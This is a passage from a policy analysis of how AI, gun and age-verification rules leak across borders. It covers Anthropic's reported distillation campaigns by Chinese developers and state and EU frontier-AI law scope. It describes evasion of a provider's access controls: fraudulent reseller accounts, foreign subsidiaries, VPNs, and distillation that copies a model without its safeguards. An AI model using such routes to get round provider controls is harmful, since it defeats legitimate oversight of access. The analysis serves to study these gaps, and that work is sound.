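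The 25-to-1 ratio depends on how much weight a court gives to adults' rights, a legal judgment that can't be made from search data. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs*, an article in a trade publication on identity checks, accuses Ford of making well-known mistakes. The publication covers companies that sell such checks, but there is reason to be careful with Ford's evidence, since a rise in searches doesn't show how many searchers were minors or whether they went on to use a VPN.

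#### What this suggests for chatbots

State chatbot laws that require only small changes to a product should leak less than age checks. Few people would pay for a VPN to avoid a notice that a companion chatbot is not human. Some might pay for one to avoid handing over a passport, or if their favourite chatbot stopped serving their state.

Companies' reactions could therefore matter more than the wording of the law. If the main chatbot companies change their products and keep serving the state, most residents will get the safer version by default. If they leave, as Pornhub did, everyone who wants the product has a reason to evade the rule or try a less careful competitor. The share of use on services that ignore the law is also worth measuring before the law takes effect, since for adult sites this made more difference than VPNs did.

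### Copying Claude through resold access

Evasion by companies can do more harm than evasion by individuals, because a company can use a service to build a competing one. One way is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

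In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis and operating a computer |
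| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers and rewriting politically sensitive questions |

The developers reached Claude through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. Checking accounts one at a time is a poor defence against this because each account may look ordinary. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts targeting the same narrow ability.

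Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A customer of an online service can switch models almost immediately, while a gun trafficker who loses a supplier may need weeks to find another.

Anthropic is well placed to count the exchanges because they took place on its own systems. It says it linked the accounts to the three companies through network addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also competes with the three companies, and it presents its findings as an argument for the tighter export controls it supports.

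These numbers don't establish Anthropic's broader claim that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. It may have learned more from other American models, or a small number of well-chosen exchanges may have been very valuable, but the count can't establish either. Anthropic also doesn't compare the resulting models with versions trained without Claude's answers, which would be the most direct way to measure what distillation added.

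Distillation makes a service more like a file. Closing a developer's accounts stops further copying, but a developer that has already collected millions of Claude's answers can keep them and train a new model on them. If it then publishes that model's weights, anyone who downloads them gets some of Claude's abilities, probably without Claude's safeguards.

#### A discount where guns carry a mark-up

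Resellers of restricted AI services may charge only about a tenth of the official price, whereas trafficked guns and smuggled chips sell at a mark-up. Resellers can offer this discount even if evading the restrictions adds to their costs, because they can spread one flat-rate subscription over many customers, pay with stolen card details or secretly supply a cheaper model. A customer who is given a cheaper model hasn't reached the restricted service, so counting resold accounts would overstate leakage. Customers also lose some privacy, because a reseller that relays their requests can read them.

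### Tighter checks on Claude's customers

Chinese companies had also been using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, where location checks would not flag them. Anthropic began to close this route in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. Anthropic argues that such owners can be forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever their subsidiaries operate.

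The rule could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to The Decoder, and it also covers customers who reach Claude through cloud companies. It shuts out, for example, the Singapore office of a Chinese retailer that wants help with invoices. Anthropic accepts this because it aims to exclude companies based on who controls them, regardless of what their staff use Claude for.

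Some companies also seem to have gotten around the ownership rule. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*, which relays a Financial Times investigation, names Ant Financial and ByteDance among those using cloud services, subsidiaries in Singapore or VPNs. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic reportedly moves tightens rules after Chinese firms bypass Claude ban* reports that this violates Anthropic's terms but breaks neither US nor Chinese law. A company that evades those terms mainly risks losing its account, while a straw purchaser of guns risks prison.

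Other companies are more cautious. In June 2026, licensing terms led the American bank JPMorgan to remove Claude from the tools its Hong Kong staff may use (Stanciuc, 2026, *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*). Like restrictions on published weights, the rule may most affect the customers who pose the least risk.

#### Sundays, time zones and passports

Anthropic has responded by looking for signs that an account's users are not where they appear to be, such as the time zone set on a user's computer. Leiphone's *AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」* (2026) reports that Anthropic also identified some accounts in Singapore from their activity on a Sunday in September. China had made that Sunday a working day to allow a longer Mid-Autumn holiday, while Singapore had not. However, a team in Singapore working that Sunday to meet a deadline would show much the same activity.

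The most controversial check involved Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. According to The Decoder, Alibaba banned its staff from using the tool because of reports that it contained hidden code that could flag users in China or users with links to a Chinese AI developer. An Anthropic employee described the code as an experiment from March to prevent account abuse. Programmers run the tool on their own computers and often let it read their work, so an undisclosed check damages trust even among customers who aren't evading the restrictions, although disclosing it would have helped evaders defeat it.

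On October 1, 2026, users in Russia, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude either, began reporting a wave of account closures. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) describes one user who had paid $200 a month for more than a year before Anthropic closed the account, so the earlier checks had either missed the user's location or not been applied strictly. Jin's *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (2026) reports that Anthropic had announced no change of policy.

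A clearer Anthropic policy took effect on November 12. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* explains that people in unsupported places are not eligible to use Claude, and neither are companies elsewhere whose controlling owners are in those places. Anthropic may ask for proof of identity after someone connects from an unsupported place. Some users said Anthropic had closed their accounts after they showed a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. For individuals, the policy depends on where they live, which a passport doesn't prove. A Chinese citizen who lives in Paris is eligible, but may find this harder to prove than a French neighbour would.

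#### How many accounts Anthropic closes

According to *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese-language history of Claude account bans (袁, 2026), Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the closures. About one appeal in nine succeeded. These reversals amount to only one closure in 270, but the true share of mistakes could be much higher because many honest users never appeal. The total also covers every kind of violation, including spam and fraud, so it doesn't show how many people lost their accounts for being in a restricted country.

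The same history cites a figure from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. In the first nine months of 2026, customers whom Anthropic later found to have broken its rules provided about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The figure is not an import share or a leakage rate, because it includes violations unrelated to location and leaves out customers whom Anthropic never caught. It does show a conflict of interest, because a provider earns money from customers in restricted places until it identifies them. Gun dealers who ignore signs of a straw purchase have the same incentive.

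Anthropic recently gave Claude a Chinese interface and began offering UnionPay, China's main card network, on its payment page, although people in mainland China still can't officially use the service. Both features would also help Chinese speakers in permitted countries, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic wants customers on the mainland.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US directive of June 12, 2026 on Mythos and Fable worked much faster than any of these checks. Anthropic withdrew both models within days and restored them on July 1. One American company controlled the only official way to reach the models, so the government didn't need to find users or inspect shipments. By contrast, when Virginia limited handgun purchases, thousands of guns that its dealers had already sold stayed in circulation.

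The directive restricted access by citizenship, which providers are poorly equipped to check. A network address may show that a user is in Ohio, but not whether they are American. A provider that hasn't already collected passports must either check everyone or withdraw the model from many people whom the rule allows to use it, so acting through a single supplier, though quick, can be imprecise.

Withdrawing a model also doesn't stop people from using a different one. Fortune (2026) reports that shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu, which trades as Knowledge Atlas, rose by more than 30 percent on the following Monday. *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, a South China Morning Post column (Lo, 2026), argues that cutting off foreigners draws attention to China's open models. However, Zhipu had just released a new model, and its shares had already risen more than eightfold since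 January, so the directive can't be credited with the whole rise. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, and they provide little evidence of how many of Anthropic's customers switched during those weeks.

Customers who switched to a weaker model lost the abilities that only Mythos and Fable had. If those abilities were what worried the government, the directive could have served its purpose even if many customers switched. But switching would have undermined the directive if the government wanted to keep foreigners from using advanced AI in general.

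### Restricting VPNs

Because so much evasion depends on masking locations, some legislators want to restrict the tools that do it. In 2025, a Wisconsin bill proposed requiring adult websites to block visitors who use VPNs. A Michigan bill went further and would have required internet companies to block the VPNs themselves.

The browsing study by Brown and colleagues allows a rough estimate of what such a rule could achieve. The estimate assumes that people who lose one option split among the remaining ones in the same proportions as before, as Knight's model also assumes for gun traffickers. The table compares a perfect block on VPNs with perfect enforcement against the websites that ignore the law.

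| For every 100 hours before the laws | Continue through VPNs | On sites that ignore the law | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| If nobody could use a VPN | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| If no site ignored the law | 75 | 0 | 25 |

Either measure would raise the reduction from 10 percent to 25 percent, but most use would continue through the route left open. The assumed proportions may be wrong, and no real policy would work perfectly. Still, the calculation suggests that restricting VPNs would achieve little while popular websites openly ignore the state's law.

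Restricting VPNs would mostly burden people who aren't evading anything. Companies use VPNs to protect staff who work from home, and journalists and people hiding from violent partners use them for safety. A VPN also hides which state a visitor is in, so a website obeying a rule like the one proposed in Wisconsin would have to turn away VPN users from the whole country or check all of their ages. One state's law would then restrict people in the other 49.

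Supporters can reply that website operators are free to refuse VPN traffic, and that some video services already do so because their licences cover only certain territories. This is a fair argument for letting website operators decide, especially if they offer users another way to prove their location. It is a weaker argument for making internet companies block VPNs, because that would affect every use of a VPN, not just visits to the restricted site.

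Blocking VPNs is also difficult. China restricts them far more severely than any US state has proposed to, yet people there still use them to reach Claude. VPN restrictions probably deter casual users, who may be most of the people a state law is concerned with, but they do little to stop organised resale. A reseller's account can be registered with a permitted address, a valid card and a real person's passport, so the three developers that Anthropic accused could have kept using such accounts even if every VPN had stopped working.

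## Rules that follow the product to where it is used

A state can regulate the companies that sell to its residents even if it can't stop those residents from masking their location. New York's gun law doesn't govern a sale in a Virginia shop, but a Virginia AI company that serves customers in New York is doing business in New York. Legislators can therefore give an AI law destination-based scope, so that it applies to any product sold or used in the jurisdiction, wherever it was made.

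### Where a company develops, sells and is used

A developer might have its office in San Francisco, train its model in a Texas data centre and sell it only in New York. One customer, a recruitment agency in Manhattan, might use the model to rank applicants for a job in Berlin.

| Basis of the rule | Whose rules could apply | How the developer could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company develops the model | Texas and California | Move the training or the staff |
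| Where it sells the model | New York | Stop selling there |
| Where people use the output | New York and Germany | Stop customers from using results there |

A rule based only on development is the easiest to avoid. Texas has no frontier law like those of California, New York and Illinois, so a rule tied to the place of training would not apply to this company. California could regulate the work done in San Francisco, but the company could move that work and keep all its customers. The advantage of such a rule is that the regulator is near the people and records it needs to inspect, and can act before anyone uses the model.

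If a rule is based on sales, a developer cannot escape it by moving. A developer that relocated to Texas or Singapore would still owe New York the same duties unless it gave up its New York customers.

A rule based on where the output is used covers the most cases, but it can bind people who don't expect it to. A developer may not know that a customer in Manhattan is using its product to choose staff for a company in Berlin.

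### The scope of the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act uses both sales and output. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, examine its three main provisions, which cover:

- companies that put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based
- organisations based in the EU that use AI systems
- companies outside the EU that provide or use an AI system whose output people use in the EU

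The third provision could cover the recruitment agency in Manhattan. It is less clear whether the provision covers the developer, because it refers to AI systems (finished products such as a chatbot), not to general-purpose models on their own. The Act generally doesn't apply to a company that sells only a model unless the company puts that model on the EU market.

Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, explains that the output rule is meant to prevent circumvention. Without it, a European company could avoid the Act by sending applicants' data abroad, having an AI system there rank them and receiving the list back. The recital refers to output that a company intends for use in the EU, while Article 2 requires only that the output is used there. A developer that never expected its customer to have a client in Berlin couldn't rely on the recital's narrower wording, because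 recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles.

### The scope of the three state laws

California, New York and Illinois all built their frontier AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They differ more in how they connect a developer to the state.

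| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required link to the state | No general clause | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | No general clause, but a filing duty with a similar link |
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
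| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |

The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026. The Illinois column follows the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The California deadline comes from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

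If the imaginary developer is large enough, New York's law applies because the developer has customers there, and would still apply even if the San Francisco office moved. "Deploy" in that law means making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. Publishing weights that New Yorkers can download therefore probably counts as deploying, even if the developer never charges anyone.

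California's law has no clause limiting it to models with a link to the state, but courts in California and Illinois presume that a state law doesn't cover conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly intended it to. The San Francisco office gives California a strong connection to this developer. Illinois has almost none, since the company has no staff, computers or customers there.

Courts may find it hard to decide where an AI company's conduct takes place. Yew and colleagues describe a case in which Google argued that Illinois's law on biometric data did not apply because the processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois network address. That reasoning also suits a chatbot, whose user types in one state while the reply comes from a server in another. It works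 less well for a duty to publish a safety framework, which has no obvious location.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement listing their addresses, contacts and major owners. This makes it easier to find someone to hold responsible, which is a practical problem for any destination-based rule. But the penalty for not filing is small. Illinois can charge $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, and a year of those daily fines is less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue.

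#### Who is left out

Size thresholds leave out many models that residents can use. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25. These counts probably miss some newer models because developers often don't disclose the computing power they used, but the state laws clearly cover far fewer models than the EU's.

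Distillation can also produce a capable model below the threshold. An early version of New York's bill covered distilled models, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If a developer trained a smaller model on Claude's answers, that model could be available throughout New York without being subject to any of the law's duties.

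Companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not covered either, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A New York business can run a Chinese open-weight model on a rented American server, and neither it nor the cloud company has to provide the state with a safety framework. The Chinese developer might have to if it is large enough, but New York would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

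### Ways to stay technically outside the EU Act

Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Avoision must comply with the letter of the law, defeat the law's purpose and save the company money. They sort possible forms of avoision into three tiers by how much of the AI Act still applies to a company.

**Scope.** In the first tier, the company tries to escape the Act altogether by arguing that its product isn't an AI system or by keeping the system away from the EU market. For example, a person outside the EU could read the AI's output and then send their own decision to Europe. The company would argue that Europeans received a human's decision, not the AI's output.

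The second tier relies on the Act's exceptions for scientific research and open-source software. A company might label commercial work as research, or publish a model under an open licence but withhold what others need to use it. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan's use of a research exception in whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

**Categories.** In the third tier, the company accepts that the Act applies but tries to qualify for a category with lighter duties. An AI system for schools may count as high-risk, so a company could present it as a general-purpose model that is also useful in education. Chrysler did something similar when it designed one of its 2001 models to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were less strict for trucks than for cars.

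Only the first tier can cause leakage across a border. The other two weaken the Act even for a company that operates entirely within the EU. All three are mainly predictions, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoision of the Act had been documented when they wrote in 2025.

Some of the predicted arguments look weak. The Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes systems that produce recommendations, so having a person approve each one would not obviously take a product outside the definition. Moving servers abroad wouldn't help an organisation based in the EU, because the second provision depends on where the organisation is. Having a person outside the EU make the decision is a harder case. Recital 22 suggests that courts should look at the purpose of such an arrangement, but if the person really did weigh the evidence independently, the AI's output might not count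 as used in the EU.

Training abroad raises a similar question about copyright. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Yew and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether that law covers training done outside the EU. Under another recital, the duty to have a policy applies wherever the training took place, but the recital doesn't settle whether the training infringed copyright.

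Companies have a financial reason to look for gaps in the rules. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 percent to development costs. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, so breaking the rules openly is risky and a technically lawful way around them is more attractive.

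### How governments and companies respond to each other

Governments act strategically, as companies do. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes governments using AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, while companies try to influence those rules or capture the regulators.

Their argument starts with a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Where rules differ, companies can take advantage of the weakest. A country can reduce this leakage by applying its own rules to everything sold there, known as destination-based scope, but if many countries do so, companies face different duties in each.

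To reduce both risks, governments with similar interests may form clubs and harmonise their rules. But harmonisation will meet resistance because AI matters so much to governments and their interests differ so widely. Lancieri and co-authors expect this to push countries towards isolationism, and they support the argument with examples from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing.

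California, New York and Illinois look like a small club. New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, although *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) shows that some differences remain. Illinois then used the same basic template. The American restrictions on chips for China resemble the last stage. But the argument doesn't predict how far either process will go, and a US state can't isolate itself as a country can, because the Constitution limits its power to obstruct trade with other states.

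### Will companies leave?

AI companies have warned both the EU and California that strict rules could drive them or their staff away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but said within days that it had no plans to do so. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a bill much stricter than the law California later passed, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied that moving would make no difference because the bill also applied to companies based elsewhere.

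Wiener was right about the incentive for a company that wanted to keep selling in California. A company might still have moved out of anger, or because it expected worse laws to follow. The governor vetoed SB 1047, so it is unknown whether any company would have left.

Abiri (2025) goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. This may be true of some rules, but the pattern is weak evidence, since rich countries with large markets tend to have both more investment and more regulation. Abiri also cites a review that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That finding may not apply to AI, because moving a factory is expensive, while a developer can move a training run by renting computers elsewhere.

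Abiri also argues that an advantage gained by deregulating would not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. If rivals can catch up that quickly, a country gains little by giving up safety rules to get ahead. This is a good reply to the claim that safety rules would deprive a country of a lasting lead, but it doesn't show that companies will stay where rules are strict.

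#### What companies have done so far

Companies have delayed or withheld individual products more often than they have left a market. Google delayed its chatbot Bard in the EU because of questions from the Irish privacy regulator, launching it there in July 2023, about two months after it became available in 180 other countries and territories. Apple brought its main AI features to European iPhones in April 2025, roughly five months after their American release, and blamed EU competition law for the delay. Meta went further and excluded EU users from some Llama models, but it was giving those models away, so it gave up little direct revenue.

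OpenAI stayed in the EU, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Anthropic and Google also signed, while Meta refused.

No developer appears to have moved its business or withdrawn a model because of the three American frontier laws, but it is too early to conclude much from this because New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 2027. Some companies are preparing to comply. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a voluntary governance framework that one company designed to meet all three states' requirements. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology lobby's campaign against the Illinois law.

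Companies haven't left over the laws that passed, but this is a poor test of the warnings because those laws require little that the largest developers weren't already doing. It reveals little about how companies would respond to a strict law. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed and that more modest ones, which mirror industry practice, became law. New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but the requirement disappeared during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. So a threat to leave can weaken a law even if no company carries it out.

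#### Market size

A company has a financial reason to leave a market when complying with its rules costs more than the profit it makes there. For example, a developer might have $500 million in revenue, the level above which the main state duties apply, all of it from the United States and divided among the states in proportion to population.

| State | Share of US population | Revenue at stake |
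|---|---|---|
| California | 11.6% | $58 million |
| New York | 5.8% | $29 million |
| Illinois | 3.7% | $19 million |
| All three | About 21% | $106 million |
| Wyoming | 0.17% | $0.9 million |

If half of revenue is profit and a state's rule costs $5 million a year to follow, the developer would leave Wyoming but stay in Illinois, where it makes about $9 million in profit. The largest developers earn many times more than this one, so their threats to leave a populous state are even less believable. Wyoming has much less leverage unless it copies a rule that companies already follow elsewhere.

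Similar laws also give a developer less reason to leave just one state. If the developer already writes a safety framework for California, it has already paid most of the cost of complying with New York's law. Withdrawing from New York would lose it $29 million in revenue and save it perhaps a few extra filings. To avoid the shared duties, it would have to leave all three states.

Whether a company complies with a state's rule or leaves the state also depends on what the rule requires. Pornhub left Florida, which has more people than New York, when the state required age checks. Age checks drive away many visitors, so complying costs the site much of its revenue in that state. By contrast, an AI developer loses hardly any customers by publishing a safety framework.

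A company that dislikes the rule might also stay and break it, because the fines are so low. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with billions in revenue, paying the fine is much cheaper than leaving, although the bad publicity might cost more than the fine.

### When one state's rule reaches the whole country

Much of what the frontier laws require can't be confined to one state. When a developer publishes its safety framework online for New Yorkers, people everywhere can read it. If it assesses a model for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards before release, customers in Texas get those safeguards too. From 2028, anyone will be able to read a summary of the yearly audits that Illinois requires.

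Companies also have a reason to work to the strictest deadline. California allows developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York allows 72 hours. A developer that operates in both states will probably set up one process that meets the shorter deadline.

These rules spread only partly because one government exports its standards. CSIS argues that the European and American frameworks developed together, and doubts that a Brussels effect explains their similarities. Many of the same companies, academics and civil-society groups helped draft both. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the group working on technical risk mitigation for the EU's code of practice. A developer may therefore follow similar practices in Texas and Germany because it helped shape both sets of rules.

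In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Joseph Dunne of the GW Regulatory Studies Center concludes that the three state laws together form a coherent system that brings American rules closer to the EU's. Residents of the other 47 states also get some of the protection.

But those residents had no vote on the laws. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that lawmakers in Sacramento and Albany should not dictate AI policy for the whole country. Kevin Frazier argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that a farmer can build new pens for pigs destined for California, but a developer can't afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. Any change that one state forces in training will therefore affect users everywhere.

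Frazier's argument is persuasive for rules about training, such as a ban on using certain data. It applies less to the current frontier laws, which mainly require documents, reports and precautions that the developer chooses. Many other rules apply only after training. A company can show a warning or require an age check in one state without changing the underlying model. Contradictory rules about training would be a problem, but the three current laws are similar enough that one framework can satisfy most of their requirements.

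### The constitutional limit on state rules

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under it, states generally may not favour their own businesses over outside ones. Courts can also strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

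The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned the pigs in Frazier's comparison. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small spaces. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, but the state imports nearly all of what they eat, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost of rebuilding pens. Pork producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business in other states. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule.

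Five justices voted to dismiss the claim that the burden on farmers outweighed the benefits to Californians, but for different reasons. Four of them thought the producers hadn't shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The fifth, Amy Coney Barrett, thought they had, but believed judges can't weigh money against a moral concern for animals. The other four justices would have let the claim continue.

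#### The permissive reading

On one reading, *Ross* largely protects the frontier laws. The laws treat developers from California and Texas alike, and a company that doesn't want to follow New York's rules can stop offering its models there. Effects in other states alone do not invalidate a law. The benefits are also easier to defend than those in *Ross*, since New Yorkers have an obvious interest in preventing deaths from AI-assisted attacks in their state. Writing a framework is also a much smaller burden than rebuilding farms.

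#### The restrictive reading

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. Perault and Ramaswamy think many state bills impose costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh their local benefits. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and therefore benefits from lighter regulation, but their argument has some support in *Ross*. Five justices, including Barrett, thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six were willing to keep weighing burdens against benefits in cases of this kind.

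A court weighing burdens against benefits could therefore reach a different result for AI. If a state required changes to training, a developer might have to change the only model it offers worldwide, which is a far heavier burden than writing a framework. The court might also doubt that the law makes the state's residents much safer when people elsewhere can use models it doesn't cover. Leakage would then both reduce the law's protection and make its burden harder to justify.

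#### How much a scope clause helps

*Ross* left in place an older concern about state laws that directly regulate transactions entirely outside the state. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law on company takeovers that could have blocked an offer even if none of the target's shareholders lived in Illinois. MultiState notes that a similar challenge to New York's AI law is less likely to succeed because a clause limits the law to models with a link to the state. California's law has no such clause, and Illinois's has one only for its filing duty, so those states' courts may have to read the limit into the laws.

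No court appears to have decided whether any of the three frontier laws violates the dormant Commerce Clause. A test could come soon, because a December 2025 presidential order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York and Illinois have not yet started enforcing theirs, but California's has applied since January 2026.

A legislature can reduce the legal risk by tying every duty to activity in the state. The state then gives up any claim over a developer that does no business there, even if someone could use that developer's model to attack the state's residents. It loses little, since it would have great difficulty enforcing its rules against such a developer anyway.

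## Common minimum rules across jurisdictions

A state that limits its AI law to products sold or used within its borders still depends on what other states allow. If the others adopt at least a basic version of the same rule, people gain less by getting the product elsewhere. The two-jurisdiction example used earlier to compare border costs gives an idea of how much this helps. One jurisdiction has a rule with a stringency of 10, and its neighbour starts with no rule and then accepts a shared minimum. The table shows the strict jurisdiction's effective stringency.

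| Neighbour's strictness | Border cost 3 | Border cost 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A common minimum of 5 adds 1.6 points when the border is hard to cross and 4.5 points when nothing impedes crossing. Shared rules therefore help more with online services than with guns. When nothing impedes crossing, they also help far more than a stricter rule at home would.

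Downloadable files are harder to regulate because users can get them from the most lenient source. The shared minimum is then roughly the rule that applies everywhere in practice, and a state gains little by going beyond it. If one country with capable developers stays out, the effective minimum is close to zero.

The United States has had a federal minimum for gun laws since the Gun Control Act, yet about a third of the guns ATF traced in 2009 had crossed a state line. Some had moved with their owners, which no minimum would prevent. But the minimum was also low enough that state laws still differed widely. New Jersey had all ten of the laws on Knight's index, while Texas had none. The Brady Act raised the minimum, which seems to have reduced the flow of guns into Chicago from the states it affected.

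### Australia's National Firearms Agreement

Australian states write their own gun laws, and until 1996 those laws differed widely. Queensland and Tasmania, for example, did not register rifles and shotguns. On April 28, 1996, a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, the federal, state and territory police ministers agreed to the National Firearms Agreement.

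The ministers agreed to ban semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns for most private owners, to register every gun, and to license only people with a "genuine reason" for owning one, which does not include self-defence. Buyers would need a separate permit for each gun and wait 28 days for it. To control trade between states, the ministers agreed to allow mail-order sales only between licensed dealers.

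The federal government could not impose these rules, because the constitution gives it no general power over guns. It does control imports, so it banned imports of the prohibited types. It also raised, for one year, the levy that helps fund public health care, and used the money to compensate owners who handed in newly illegal guns. The buyback collected about 650,000 guns. When some states wavered, the prime minister, John Howard, threatened to hold a referendum on giving the federal government power over guns.

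The agreement is not a law, and the states have put it into their own statutes unevenly. In 2017 Philip Alpers and Amélie Rossetti reviewed those statutes for the campaign group Gun Control Australia and concluded that no state or territory had ever fully complied. Several had dropped the 28-day wait for people who already owned a gun. Queensland for a time did not count deactivated handguns as firearms, and some of these ended up back in working order on the black market. Some states have also gone beyond the agreement. In March 2025 Western Australia became the first to cap the number of guns one person may own.

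#### What the evaluations found

In 2016, Chapman, Alpers and Jones found that the rate of gun deaths was already falling by about 3 percent a year before the 1996 agreement and fell by about 5 percent a year afterwards. They could not attribute the faster decline to the new laws, because suicides and homicides without guns also began to fall after 1996.

A comparison between Australian states gives stronger evidence. In 2010 Leigh and Neill found that gun suicides fell most in the states where owners had handed in the most guns per person, and they estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80 percent. They estimated a similar drop in gun homicides, but that estimate is much less certain because Australia has few gun homicides.

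The drop in mass shootings is the best-known result. Australia had 13 shootings that killed at least five victims in the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, and then none until 2018. So long a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but something other than the law could have contributed. New Zealand also went more than a decade without a mass shooting after 1997, although it still allowed many semi-automatic rifles. In 2019 a gunman used such weapons to kill 51 people in Christchurch.

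None of these studies measured how many guns moved between Australian states before and after the agreement. They evaluated strict national rules as a package, including the buyback, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from removing differences between states.

#### After the Bondi Beach shooting

On December 14, 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. One of them held a New South Wales gun licence and had six registered guns. New South Wales's own strict laws allowed these weapons, so better alignment with neighbouring states would not have kept them out.

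The next day, federal and state leaders agreed to renegotiate the 1996 agreement, limit how many guns a person can own and speed up work on a national gun register. They had agreed in 2023 to create the register, and until it is ready, police in each state rely mainly on that state's records. By the end of December, New South Wales had capped most owners at four guns and farmers and sport shooters at ten. In January 2026, the federal parliament passed laws for a new buyback, tighter import controls and wider use of intelligence in background checks.

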